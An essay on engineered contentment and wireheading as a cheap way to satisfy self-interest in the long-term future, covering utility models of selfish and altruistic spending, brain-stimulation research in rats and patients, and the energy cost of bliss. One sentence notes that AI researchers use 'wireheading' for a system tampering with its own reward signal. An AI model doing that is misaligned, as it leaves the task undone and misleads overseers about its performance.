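# Engineered contentment and wireheading as a cheap way to satisfy self-interest

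## The claim that selfish wants could be met cheaply

Engineered contentment is a lasting state, produced by technology, in which a person feels satisfied and wants little more. No existing technology reliably does this. The idea is relevant to the long-term future because whoever controls the resources of that future may want a great deal for themselves. If technology could give them pleasure or contentment directly, a negligible share of those resources might satisfy them, leaving the rest for other ends.

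A hypothetical woman controls a galaxy whose stars give off something like 10^37 watts, and she plans to use all of that energy for herself, on palaces, monuments and endless entertainment. An engineer offers her a device that would safely keep her in permanent bliss on about a kilowatt, roughly the electricity one household uses. If she accepts and then wants nothing more for herself, she has met her own wants with about one part in 10^34 of the galaxy's power. If she refuses, or if she accepts and still wants the monuments, she goes on using the galaxy for herself.

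Cannon (2013) makes the reader much the same offer in *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?*, a post on his blog. He describes brain stimulation, by implant or wirelessly, whose pleasure never fades and never leaves one full or tired, while a computer keeps it at the maximum from moment to moment. These conditions remove the ordinary reasons for refusing a pleasure, such as boredom or a hangover, and leave the question of whether one wants it at all.

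Her answer affects other people too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. If so, a peaceful and rich future could still fall far short because the people who held its resources used them for something else. According to the essay, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its contributors, once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments, only one of which concerns abundance, raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

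Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that humanity could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars if no other civilisation is out there. If each of the eight billion people now alive took the whole output of one star for private use, they would take up less than a hundred-millionth of the lower figure. Ordinary greed in a population of ordinary size would therefore use very little of what is available. Resources could still run short if wants grew as fast as the means of meeting them, or if a few people each held a large part of the whole.

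### The argument from abundance

Forethought gives a general reason to expect that sufficiently rich people would run short of things to want for themselves, even without a device that engineers contentment. On its account, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do more or less all the intellectual work that people do), the people who decide how society goes would be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences. The returns to self-interested spending fall quickly, as a second house adds less than the first. The returns to altruistic spending fall more slowly and perhaps not at all, since a second thousand people lifted out of misery may count for as much as the first thousand. People therefore spend mainly on themselves while resources are scarce. As they grow richer, they shift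 towards altruistic spending, because the next unit does more for their altruistic preferences than for their selfish ones. With enough wealth, even people with a weak preference for promoting the good would spend almost everything on it.

Suppose a person gets utility a·ln(c) from spending c on herself and b·g from spending g on others, where c and g add up to her wealth. An extra unit spent on herself adds a/c, which shrinks as c grows, while an extra unit spent on others always adds b. She therefore spends everything on herself until c reaches a/b, and gives away everything beyond that. If a/b is ten million dollars, she gives away nothing when she has one million, 99% when she has a billion, and all but one part in a hundred million when she has a quadrillion. If b were a million times smaller, the threshold would rise to ten trillion dollars, which is still only 1% of a quadrillion.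 Unless b is exactly zero, she gives to others once she is rich enough.

Bostrom and colleagues call the corresponding ideal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematicians' letter for a very small quantity. They argue that in a rich enough world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. For example, if a state were so wealthy that spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid would give everybody on Earth an excellent quality of life, it would be of secondary importance whether it gave 1% or 10%. Their argument concerns generous values that a tiny share of resources can satisfy and that nobody opposes except for the resources they would use, so the powerful could honour those values and keep the other 99.9%. In Forethought's argument, the selfish wants are the ones that run out, and altruistic wants absorb the remaining resources, so only this version leaves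 a galaxy free for altruistic use.

It also depends on altruistic returns fading more slowly than selfish ones. If both fade at the same rate, so that b·ln(g) replaces b·g in the model, the person spends the fixed share a/(a+b) on herself however rich she becomes. The modest giving of today's billionaires fits this version of the model at least as well as the original.

Forethought is cautious about its own argument for related reasons. It expects a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends than now, but it does not consider abundance a strong reason to expect that most of them will. Some people may want things for themselves without limit, like a collector for whom twice as many galaxies are twice as good. And if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, and those may not be altruistic.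 People who want to spread a creed, or to see everyone follow one moral code, can use as many galaxies as people who want to help others.

In an online exchange about the uses of AI, one writer argued that if engineers learned to make AI do what people want, people would mostly use it to raise their own consumption. He cited a breakdown of American household spending in which gifts and charity came to 3.1%. Another replied that, looking a million years ahead, he expected selfish desires to be "fairly easily satiated", so moral values, which can keep absorbing resources, would dominate spending. He added that his imagination might be failing him. The first writer doubted this because people today are far richer than their ancestors, yet it is not obvious that they give away a larger fraction of their income.

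That observation deserves some weight, but perhaps less than it first seems to. It comes from a world where people can buy the usual causes of satisfaction, such as food, houses, company and travel, but not satisfaction itself. If a technology let them buy satisfaction directly, past spending would be a poor guide to what followed. But new technology could also make selfish wants more expensive to meet. Forethought notes that more advanced technology would give people greater scope for spending on themselves, and some of the new luxuries might be very expensive.

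### Wireheading, contentment and two kinds of desire

The device in the galaxy owner's case is an example of wireheading, which means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain or reward signal rather than through its normal causes. AI researchers also use the word for a system that tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was for.

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction, most probably from Larry Niven, whose stories feature addicts with an electric current running to the pleasure centre of the brain. Its date is less certain. People usually credit his 1969 novella "The Organleggers", which he later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". But in a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who browsed the novella again found only "current addiction", and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973. Another contributor remembered the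 word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), though nobody in the thread checked. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists "wirehead" as a term for a hardware enthusiast, probably derived from slang for a person addicted to electrical brain stimulation.

Wireheading and engineered contentment overlap but are not the same. A drug, an edited gene or a well-made virtual world might produce contentment without a wire. A person may also get intense pleasure from a wire and still constantly crave more, like Niven's addicts, who sit under the current until they die of neglect. This difference affects how many resources it takes to satisfy someone. A contented controller has stopped asking for more, but one who keeps asking for stronger pleasure, or for a thousand copies of herself to share it, would take far more to satisfy.

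Whether engineered contentment would give people what they want depends on what their desires are about. An experience-directed desire is one that certain feelings or experiences would fully satisfy. A world-directed desire is satisfied only if something is true outside one's own mind. One test is whether a perfect illusion would satisfy the desire. A convincing simulation of a cheering crowd would satisfy a man's desire to feel admired. But his desire to be admired requires actual admirers, so a fake crowd would not satisfy it, even if he never found out. Both desires are self-interested because both are about his own life, so a selfish desire need not be about feelings. Much of the dispute over engineered contentment is about how much of human self-interest is world-directed.

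### The argument in five premises

In the cheap-contentment argument below, the controllers are the people or other agents who decide how the long-term future's resources are used, and the surplus is whatever resources are left after they have met their self-interested desires.

1. Technology can produce lasting pleasure or contentment.
2. Producing it costs almost nothing in comparison with what controllers own.
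3. What controllers want for themselves is, at bottom, such states.
4. Controllers would accept these states when offered them.
5. Once satisfied, controllers would leave the surplus to other ends.

If all five premises hold, nearly all resources go to ends other than the controllers' self-interest. This argument goes further than the one from abundance, where the returns to selfish spending fall but may not fall far without a great deal of wealth. Here a device is enough to saturate selfish desires, so that more resources add almost nothing. Premise 3 is true even of the collector of galaxies if he wants them for the thrill of owning them, and the device can then give him that thrill without the galaxies.

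The argument depends on five premises. Someone who thought each was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. But the conclusion can be partly true. Controllers will presumably differ, and if the argument is sound for those who own half of the resources, that half still becomes available.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, because people normally take what they want when they can have it without giving anything up. But either premise can be true while the other is false. In the first case, the galaxy owner's wishes for herself really are only about how she feels. She builds monuments for the pride they give her, and an exact copy of that feeling would leave her missing nothing. She may still refuse the device, perhaps because she distrusts the engineer, is disgusted by the thought of a wire in her head, or mistakenly believes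 that she cares about the monuments for their own sake. Premise 3 is then true of her but premise 4 is false, and she uses the galaxy to build monuments.

Her neighbour wants to bring up his children well and finish a history of his planet, and considers permanent bliss a waste of a life. One bad evening he tries the device and never takes it off. Premise 4 is true of him, but premise 3 is false. Like most smokers who wish they did not smoke, he is drawn to something he does not value. Niven describes the same conflict in a later novel, *The Ringworld Engineers*, in which a main character is a former wirehead trying to quit.

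In the neighbour's case, the device may free a galaxy without satisfying anything he cared about. He has stopped pursuing his hopes for his children and his book, but they remain unfulfilled. So a forecast of where the resources go could be correct even if premise 3 were wrong, provided the temptation was strong enough. Relying on this would be risky, because controllers with long lives and excellent advisers could anticipate the temptation and lock the device away, as people who know their weaknesses already do with smaller temptations. Acceptance is far more secure when people also value what they are accepting.

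Premise 3 resembles psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain, but it has to be narrower or it would undermine premise 5. If psychological hedonism were true without restriction, controllers would have no ultimate desires left once the device was running, so they would have no motive to spend the surplus on anybody. At best, they would not mind if someone else took it. They would spend the surplus themselves only if they also had a desire that was not about their own feelings, though the model above suggests that a very faint one would be enough. The argument therefore applies to people who want nothing for themselves except good feelings but who also care, at least slightly, about something beyond themselves.

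### Forecast and evaluation

Hedonism about well-being holds that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. This view is separate from psychological hedonism. It could be true of a man who cares only about fame, in which case he would be pursuing the wrong thing. If hedonism about well-being is false, a woman who wants only pleasure might be mistaken about her own good.

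The cheap-contentment argument is a forecast. Its premises concern what technology can do and what controllers will want, choose and leave alone, so it does not depend on hedonism about well-being. Whether people would accept permanent bliss is a separate question from whether it would be good for them, and even a proof that it makes for a bad life would not show that anyone will refuse it. People have used Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person floating in a tank any experience they like, in arguments about both questions, which is one reason the two are so often confused.

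The evaluation can still affect the forecast, because controllers may ask what is good for them and act on the answer. Forethought points out that rival theories of well-being mostly agree at present, since things like health help with nearly everything, but that they would diverge as technology allowed people to optimise for one theory. A life optimised for pleasure might drift towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants would find little to envy in that life. Two equally selfish and well-advised controllers could therefore choose very differently, one wanting bliss that takes a kilowatt to sustain and the other wanting whatever resources would fulfil a long list of wishes.

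How much the evaluation matters in itself depends on how many people end up content in this way. If ten controllers take the device and it turns out to be bad for them, ten lives go badly, but the stars they no longer want become available for other uses. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable resources could support something like 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining life of the universe. With so few wireheads and so large a surplus, the forecast matters far more than the evaluation. The evaluation matters much more if contentment spreads to everybody, by choice or because controllers impose it, since the future would then be about as good as a contented life is.

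## Pleasure, wanting and contentment in the brain

The first premise of the cheap-contentment argument is that technology can produce lasting pleasure or contentment. Researchers have gathered evidence on this since the 1950s by sending electric current into the brains of rats and, later, patients. They found early on that animals and people will work extremely hard for the current. Researchers still disagree about whether any of them enjoyed it, and very little of the research addresses whether it left them content.

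### Liking, wanting and contentment

Brain scientists distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. People mostly want what they like, but in ordinary life either can occur without the other. A man may keep refreshing a news site at midnight although he stopped enjoying it an hour ago. A woman may love an old song she hears in a shop, though she would never have bothered to put it on.

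Contentment differs from both pleasure and wanting. Someone in the middle of a bad divorce can enjoy an ice cream without being content, and a gardener with a sore back may feel no particular pleasure but be satisfied with how things are. Contentment is also more than an absence of wanting, since severely depressed people may want almost nothing and be miserable, while a contented person can still want a cup of coffee and get up to make it. Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, note that people have long thought well-being needs at least two ingredients, pleasure and a sense of meaning or engagement in life. If so, a device that supplied only pleasure could leave a person short of contentment.

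The word "wanting" is also ambiguous. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts it in quotation marks when he means the pull of a reward. This pull typically comes in short surges when a person meets or imagines something associated with the reward, and it depends on brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine. Considered desire for a goal is different, and rests on what a person remembers and expects. The pull normally makes that desire more urgent, but in addiction it can work against it, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes he did not smoke.

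An electrode that produced only wanting would not support premise 1, because it would make the galaxy owner crave the current but give her no satisfaction when she got it.

### Rats that worked for a current

*James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) recounts how James Olds, a psychologist with almost no training in brain surgery, tried to put an electrode into a rat's midbrain and by mistake placed it well forward of there. Olds let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did so when the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to go back there, and if he changed the corner, the rat changed its preference. He and Peter Milner, who had taught him the surgery, then let rats press a bar to stimulate themselves, and published the results in 1954. Norgren, who later worked in Olds's laboratory, explains that psychologists at the time equated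 reinforcement with reward and took reward to mean pleasure. So the public soon heard that Olds had found the brain's pleasure centre, although he had measured how often rats sought more stimulation.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box in which a rat could step on a pedal to send a burst of current into its brain. Each burst lasted at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get another. With no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay below the only opening they could look out of, and five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 an hour or more, and it reached 7,000 at the most effective sites. Rewarding sites were widespread. In an early attempt at a random sample, Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes across the midbrain and forebrain, and rats sought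 the current at 36 of them and avoided it at 11.

Olds also tested whether rats preferred the current to food. In a 1956 article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* excerpts, he describes keeping a rat from food for 24 hours and then putting it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, and always stopped at that point without going on to the food. In a later test, rats had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats crossing for food after a day without it. Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as the drive for food in some cases.

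He considered that the rats might have no real interest in the current and might be pressing out of a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box. To test this, he made them run a maze for the current. On the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, their average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. The rats evidently remembered the current and went to get it. This rules out a simple involuntary paw movement, but it does not show that the rats felt pleasure, because a maze associated with a reward is the kind of cue that triggers wanting.

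Olds's results on satiation are more awkward for anyone hoping to engineer contentment. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and sex, kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Others given an hour a day kept up a steady rate for months, and none of these animals showed any sign of satiation. A rat with an electrode further forward, however, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24. Olds called this genuine satiation, and he may be right. An animal that stops when it has had enough is closer to contentment than one that presses until it is exhausted. But this rat might also have slowed down because the current was losing its effect.

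Another observation in the 1956 article fits poorly with the idea that the rat was in bliss. When Olds turned off the current, the animal pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep. A single free burst of current would start it pressing again, much as one salted peanut makes people reach for another. Hunger does not vanish so quickly when the food runs out. The rat's interest seems to have depended heavily on the burst it had just received.

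### Patients with a button

Unlike rats, people can describe what brain stimulation feels like. Around 1970, the New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young man known as patient B-19 a button connected to electrodes in his brain. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, in an experiment no ethics committee would now allow. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours. He described pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath hoped to treat mental illness this way, but his patients' relief ended when the stimulation stopped.

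*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain who came closer than B-19 to years of self-stimulation. To relieve her pain, surgeons had put an electrode into her thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and she could control the current herself. The stimulation turned out to produce erotic sensations, often with an undercurrent of anxiety and intense thirst. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to keep it away from her, then soon demanded it back.

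Her case is the closest real one to wireheading, and it gives little support to the idea that wireheading brings contentment. What she felt sounds like pleasure. But she begged her family to hide the device, so she plainly did not have what she desired. She also altered the equipment to get a stronger dose, which suggests she was not content with the dose she had. This is only one case, of a woman already in chronic pain, and her electrode was not placed to produce pleasure.

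### Did the electrodes produce pleasure?

Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach think the name "pleasure electrode" was largely a mistake. They think many of the famous electrodes produced intense wanting and rather little liking. If they are right, 26 hours of pressing is evidence that the rat wanted the stimulation very strongly, but almost no evidence of how good the rat felt.

Part of the case comes from other behavior the electrodes set off. Berridge recounts that when experimenters in the 1960s gave rats bursts of current without making them work for it, the rats would suddenly start to eat, drink, mate or look after young. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats (1962)* reports that every animal whose electrode set off eating also pressed a pedal at a high rate to get the current. This puzzled psychologists of the time, who thought hunger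 was unpleasant and reward was relief from it, so a current that made a rat hungrier should have been a punishment. Both effects make sense if the current makes whatever is at hand more attractive, including the food and the pedal.

Berridge cites similar effects in people. Doctors switched on an electrode in a German patient's nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the forebrain that is central to reward. Just afterwards, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he visited it the day after the operation. A woman with an electrode in a different region became impossible to interrupt and, according to her neurologists, fell in love with two of them. Both patients seem to have suddenly had too much motivation and directed it at whatever was nearby.

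Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine, for decades reputed to be the brain's pleasure chemical, is not needed to enjoy sweet tastes. Researchers measured pleasure by facial reactions, which do not depend on how hard an animal works. Rats, monkeys and human infants respond to sweet tastes with recognisable movements of the mouth and tongue, and to bitter ones with gapes, as *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains. When experimenters destroy nearly all the dopamine in a rat's forebrain, the rat stops seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds it, but it still makes the usual facial movements when given sugar water by mouth. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a review mainly about psychoanalysis, cites this work and adds that raising dopamine is not enough to produce pleasure in people.

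Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease, which act directly on dopamine receptors, provide something like the reverse experiment. Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. The compulsions typically fade when doctors lower the dose. Patients do not seem to enjoy the gambling or shopping any more than before, and they often find the compulsions disturbing.

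Liking seems to depend on a handful of "hedonic hotspots" rather than on dopamine. Berridge and others have found these hotspots in rats, each about a cubic millimetre in size, scattered from the brainstem to the cortex. Injecting one with substances that resemble the brain's own opioids or cannabinoids doubles or triples the rat's pleased reactions to sugar. The same injection a little further along in the same structure may make the rat eat more without liking the food any better, and at some sites it makes the rat like the food less. Several hotspots also have to act together, because blocking one cancels the effect of stimulating another. Wanting, by contrast, depends on a large and robust system. Berridge suggests that this is why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. It would also explain why electrodes that surgeons placed in roughly the right area caused cravings much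 more often than bliss.

Research in people provides some confirmation. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers a drug that blocks opioid receptors and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money. The drug reduced the pleasure of the pictures more than that of the symbols. It also lowered activity in reward regions when the picture appeared but not while the volunteers were waiting for it, as expected if opioids matter more for liking than for wanting. The experiment only reduced pleasure, and did not test whether pleasure can be increased and sustained.

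This reading is open to doubt because a rat's facial expression is not itself a feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that verbal reports are the best evidence of emotion and assumes, until someone shows otherwise, that animals' defensive reactions involve no feeling. Berridge calls this a double standard, since nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, and good evidence should be enough in both cases. He also argues that emotional reactions can occur without being felt. In one experiment, thirsty people who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them then poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, though their reported mood had not changed. This second argument helps against LeDoux's definition of emotion, but it makes the rat evidence harder to use here. If liking can go unfelt, a rat's pleased face does not guarantee felt pleasure,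 which is what the galaxy owner would be buying.

The reports from patients are also more mixed than the reading suggests. B-19 said he felt pleasure, and Portenoy's patient had erotic sensations. Sexual arousal is partly a state of wanting, but most people would say it is pleasant, so an electrode that produced wanting may also have produced pleasure. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a forum post that largely accepts Berridge's view, acknowledges a few exceptions in which electrodes did produce liking. Norgren mentions an older finding that may be another. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of cats and got purring from only three, all in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds's rats would later press fastest. Cats also purr when they are hurt or frightened, so this is only weak evidence of liking.

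The distinction between liking and wanting seems well supported, and hours of button-pressing are poor evidence of pleasure. The stronger claim, that the classic electrodes produced almost no pleasure, is more doubtful because it relies on old transcripts and studies of rats tasting sugar. Even if true, it would not refute premise 1. It would mean that early researchers stimulated the wrong places, and the hotspot research suggests where better ones might be.

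### Patients who felt better

The patients who come closest to engineered contentment had electrodes implanted to improve mood or reduce anxiety as treatment for psychiatric illness. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens. When his doctors tried different voltages, his happiness rose with the voltage until, near the top of the range, he found it overwhelming. They settled on a lower setting that controlled his symptoms. Although his symptoms had not returned, he later asked them to turn it up a little so that he would be happier over the following weeks, and they refused.

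This is much better evidence for premise 1 than thousands of presses on a lever. The man described a happy mood, which is broader than a pleasant sensation, and it rose and fell with the voltage. He also made his request thoughtfully. Unlike Portenoy's patient, he asked for a modest increase and accepted the refusal. Cannon's imagined computer keeps pleasure as high as possible, but this man did not want the maximum, and a real customer might also prefer a middle setting. Because the doctors refused, nobody found out whether the higher setting would have kept its effect for a year, or whether he would have asked for another increase.

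Trials of deep brain stimulation for depression have followed patients for years, with mixed results. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in 90 people whom other treatments had failed. All of them had electrodes implanted, but a third had the current left off for six months without being told. By the end of that time, 20% of those with the current on had improved substantially, against 17% of those with it off, which is no real difference. Everyone then received stimulation, and after two years about half had improved, but there was no longer a comparison group, and some of them might have got better anyway. In 2025, Valerie Voon, Bomin Sun and colleagues reported on 26 patients in China who received stimulation in and near the nucleus accumbens. Half of them improved substantially and about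 a third reached remission. These are good results for people who had been ill for a long time, but this study had no comparison group either.

These trials have a more basic limitation as evidence that contentment could be engineered with few resources, because they recruited very unhappy people and tried to bring them up to normal. A treatment that relieves depression may do nothing for someone who is already fairly happy, just as a painkiller does not make a healthy person feel better than well. Doctors have had good reasons not to implant electrodes in healthy volunteers, so almost nothing is known about what stimulation would do for someone like the galaxy owner.

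### Tolerance and adaptation

Cannon stipulated that his wire's pleasure never fades, but ordinary pleasures fade for several reasons. The simplest is tolerance, in which the same dose has less effect with repeated use. When somebody takes an opioid regularly, the receptors on their nerve cells respond less strongly, and the cells withdraw some of those receptors from their surface. A device that flooded the hotspots with opioids would presumably cause tolerance too.

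Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after good or bad events. In the best-known study, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 and the others at 3.8, a difference small enough to be chance, and the winners took less pleasure in everyday things. The study was small and did not follow anyone over time. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used records of several thousand Swedish lottery players and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade but had much smaller effects on happiness. So adaptation is real but incomplete, and it may be weaker for contentment with one's life than for day-to-day mood.

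Pleasure also changes with what the body needs. The tenth spoonful of the same pudding is less pleasant than the first. Berridge describes rats that learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. They found the water disgusting and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely short of salt overnight. The next day the rats jumped on the lever and licked it, although they had not yet tasted the salty water while short of salt.

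The rat's changed reaction suggests why pleasure might fade by design. Pleasure helps steer an animal towards what it currently lacks, and could not do this if it stayed at the same level whatever the animal did. An animal that remained delighted with its last meal would be slow to look for another. Some people therefore suspect that permanent pleasure is impossible in principle.

I think this inference goes too far, because it confuses what pleasure is for with what a brain can do. Pain serves to signal damage, yet chronic pain can last for decades after it has stopped doing so. There is no obvious reason why a pleasant state could not also outlast its usefulness. Some people have an unusually high mood all their lives, so a human brain can evidently sustain one. Olds's rats also pressed the lever at the same rate for months. That is evidence about wanting more than liking, but it shows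 that at least one effect of brain stimulation need not wear off.

Tolerance therefore looks like a hard engineering problem. A device might rotate between hotspots, give the receptors time to recover, or adjust itself from moment to moment based on brain measurements. More radical methods might change whatever sets a person's normal mood. Each method would only have to stop adaptation from undoing one particular effect.

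A less familiar obstacle is that the hotspot experiments show only that an existing pleasure can be increased, not that pleasure can be created from nothing. They measured how injections changed a rat's reaction to sugar. Wanting is similar. When experimenters used amphetamine to keep a rat's dopamine high for an hour, its wanting surged when a cue for the reward appeared and died down within a minute or so after the cue had gone. If liking works the same way, an engineer may need to give people something to be pleased about, real or simulated, as well as adjusting how pleased they are. Contentment probably needs this even more, if it includes a sense that one's life has some meaning.

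Seventy years of experiments have produced very strong compulsion, some pleasure, and relief for some people with severe depression, but no well-documented case of a person whom a device made lastingly content and who wanted little more. Premise 1 is still plausible for the long-term future, since nothing known about the brain rules out such a state and controllers might have centuries to work on it. But the engineer would have to aim for contentment specifically, because a device that copied the old electrodes could leave its owner constantly trying to get a stronger current, like Portenoy's patient.

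## What lifelong contentment would cost

The second premise of the cheap-contentment argument is that producing contentment takes almost none of the resources that controllers own. Energy is a convenient measure of these resources, since wires, drugs and virtual worlds all need it, and so do the people who use them.

### The energy bill

The human brain runs on about 20 W. In *Brain power*, Balasubramanian (2021) points out that this is a quarter of what his computer needed while he typed the article. Over eighty years, a brain would use about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as the average American accounts for in about two months.

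A brain also needs a body, or something that does the body's work. Burger, Weinberger and Marquet (2017), in *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density*, put the power of a hunter-gatherer's body at about 120 W, and total use in the most developed nations, including fuel and electricity, at more than 10,000 W per person. The US Energy Information Administration's *How much energy does a person use in a year* (2024) gives a similar figure for the United States, 279 million British thermal units per person in 2023, or about 9.3 kW. That total includes energy used by factories and lorries and lost at power stations, so it is a fair measure of a whole way of life. The world average in 2022 was about 2.5 kW.

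The International Astronomical Union set the standard value for the Sun's output, 3.828 × 10^26 W, in *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015).

| Use | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 20 W | 5 × 10^-26 |
| One body | about 100 W | 2.6 × 10^-25 |
| One person living as rich people do now | 10 kW | 2.6 × 10^-23 |
| Ten billion such people | 10^14 W | 2.6 × 10^-13 |

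*Life's Energy and Information* puts humanity's power use in 2015 at 17 trillion watts. Ten billion people living at 10 kW each would use about six times as much. The Sun emits enough energy to supply them for a year in about eight millionths of a second. Even if the device and its upkeep needed a billion times more power, the total would be less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. This estimate leaves out the energy controllers might use to protect themselves, which could be much more.

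So contentment takes little energy per person. But how much of a galaxy a controller keeps also depends on how much bliss she wants.

### A desire that saturates

A simple model shows what happens if her selfish desires saturate. A controller has resources R, spends c on herself and leaves R − c to other ends. She chooses c to make this sum as large as possible:

s(1 − e^(−c/k)) + a(R − c)

Here s is the weight she gives to her own satisfaction and a is the weight she gives to each unit that goes to other ends. (In the earlier model of abundance, a stood for the selfish weight.) The constant k measures how slowly her selfish desires saturate. She has 63% of the satisfaction she could ever get once she has spent k on herself, and 95% once she has spent 3k.

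As in the earlier model, she stops spending on herself when an extra unit would do as much for her elsewhere. Here an extra unit spent on herself adds (s/k)e^(−c/k), which falls to a at

c = k·ln(s/(ak))

if she can afford that much. Her total resources R do not appear in this formula. Beyond that point, a richer controller spends no more on herself than a poorer one.

Suppose s = 1000, k = 1 and a = 0.001. This controller is extremely selfish, since the first resources she spends on herself are worth a million times as much to her as the same resources spent on other ends. Her best c is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If R is 100, she keeps nearly 14% of it. If R is a billion, she still keeps 13.8, about one part in 72 million. That gives her 99.9999% of the satisfaction she could get.

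Making her more selfish changes this surprisingly little. If a, the weight she puts on others, were a billion times smaller, she would spend about 34.5 on herself instead of 13.8. In the earlier model, where selfish satisfaction rose with the logarithm of spending, the same change would have raised her spending on herself a billionfold. A logarithm rises without limit, but satisfaction in this model has a maximum, and near that maximum more spending adds almost no satisfaction.

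Her spending depends much more on k. If k were 1,000 instead of 1, she would spend about 6,900 on herself. A better device lowers k because it gives the same satisfaction for fewer resources. Halving k from 1 would reduce her spending from 13.8 to about 7.3. People usually have this case in mind when they say that technology could make selfishness cheap.

### A desire that does not

The result changes completely if her selfish desire is linear in resources, so that twice the resources always satisfy it twice as much. Replace the first term with b·c, where b is the value to her of each unit she spends on herself. The sum becomes

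b·c + a(R − c) = aR + (b − a)c

If b is larger than a, the controller keeps everything, because every unit does more for her when she spends it on herself. If a is larger, she gives everything away. When a is 0.001, a controller whose b is 0.0011 keeps the whole billion and one whose b is 0.0009 keeps nothing, although their characters are almost the same.

Better technology can then increase selfish spending. Suppose b is 0.0006 at the current price of bliss, so she gives everything away. If an engineer halves the price, each unit buys twice as much bliss, so b rises to 0.0012 and she keeps everything. In the saturating case, the same improvement nearly halved what she spent on herself.

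Real people presumably have selfish desires of both shapes. If b·c is added to the saturating model, she still spends the first few units on the saturating desires, and she keeps the rest for herself only if b is larger than a. With s = 1000 and k = 1, a linear desire with b = 0.0011 starts out about a million times weaker than the saturating ones. While she is poor, neither she nor an observer would be likely to notice it. But if she eventually controlled a galaxy, she would keep it for herself, because this desire is slightly stronger than her similarly faint concern for other ends. This makes it hard to predict what controllers will do from how people spend money now.

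We can calculate the total cost of contentment from its price per unit only if the buyer would stop at some number of units. Whether contentment is cheap therefore depends on whether the desire for it has a limit, and technology alone cannot make it cheap.

### How pleasure itself becomes expensive

Desires for pleasure, like desires for things such as monuments, may never saturate. Some of Forethought's examples of linear selfish desires concern only pleasure. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 identical blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Both preferences are coherent. She might also want her bliss to be ever more intense.

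A longer life requires few extra resources while the stars are burning anyway. A person who lives on 10 kW takes the same tiny share of the Sun's output in her billionth year as in her first. That changes if she wants to go on living after the stars have burned out, because she will not be able to use any fuel that burns now. Suppose that the galaxy in the earlier example gave off its 10^37 W for ten billion years. If its owner could store that energy and release it slowly, it would run her one-kilowatt device for about 10^44 years. If she counts every one of those years equally, she has a reason to save all the energy for herself and leave nothing for anyone else, even though she uses only a kilowatt at a time.

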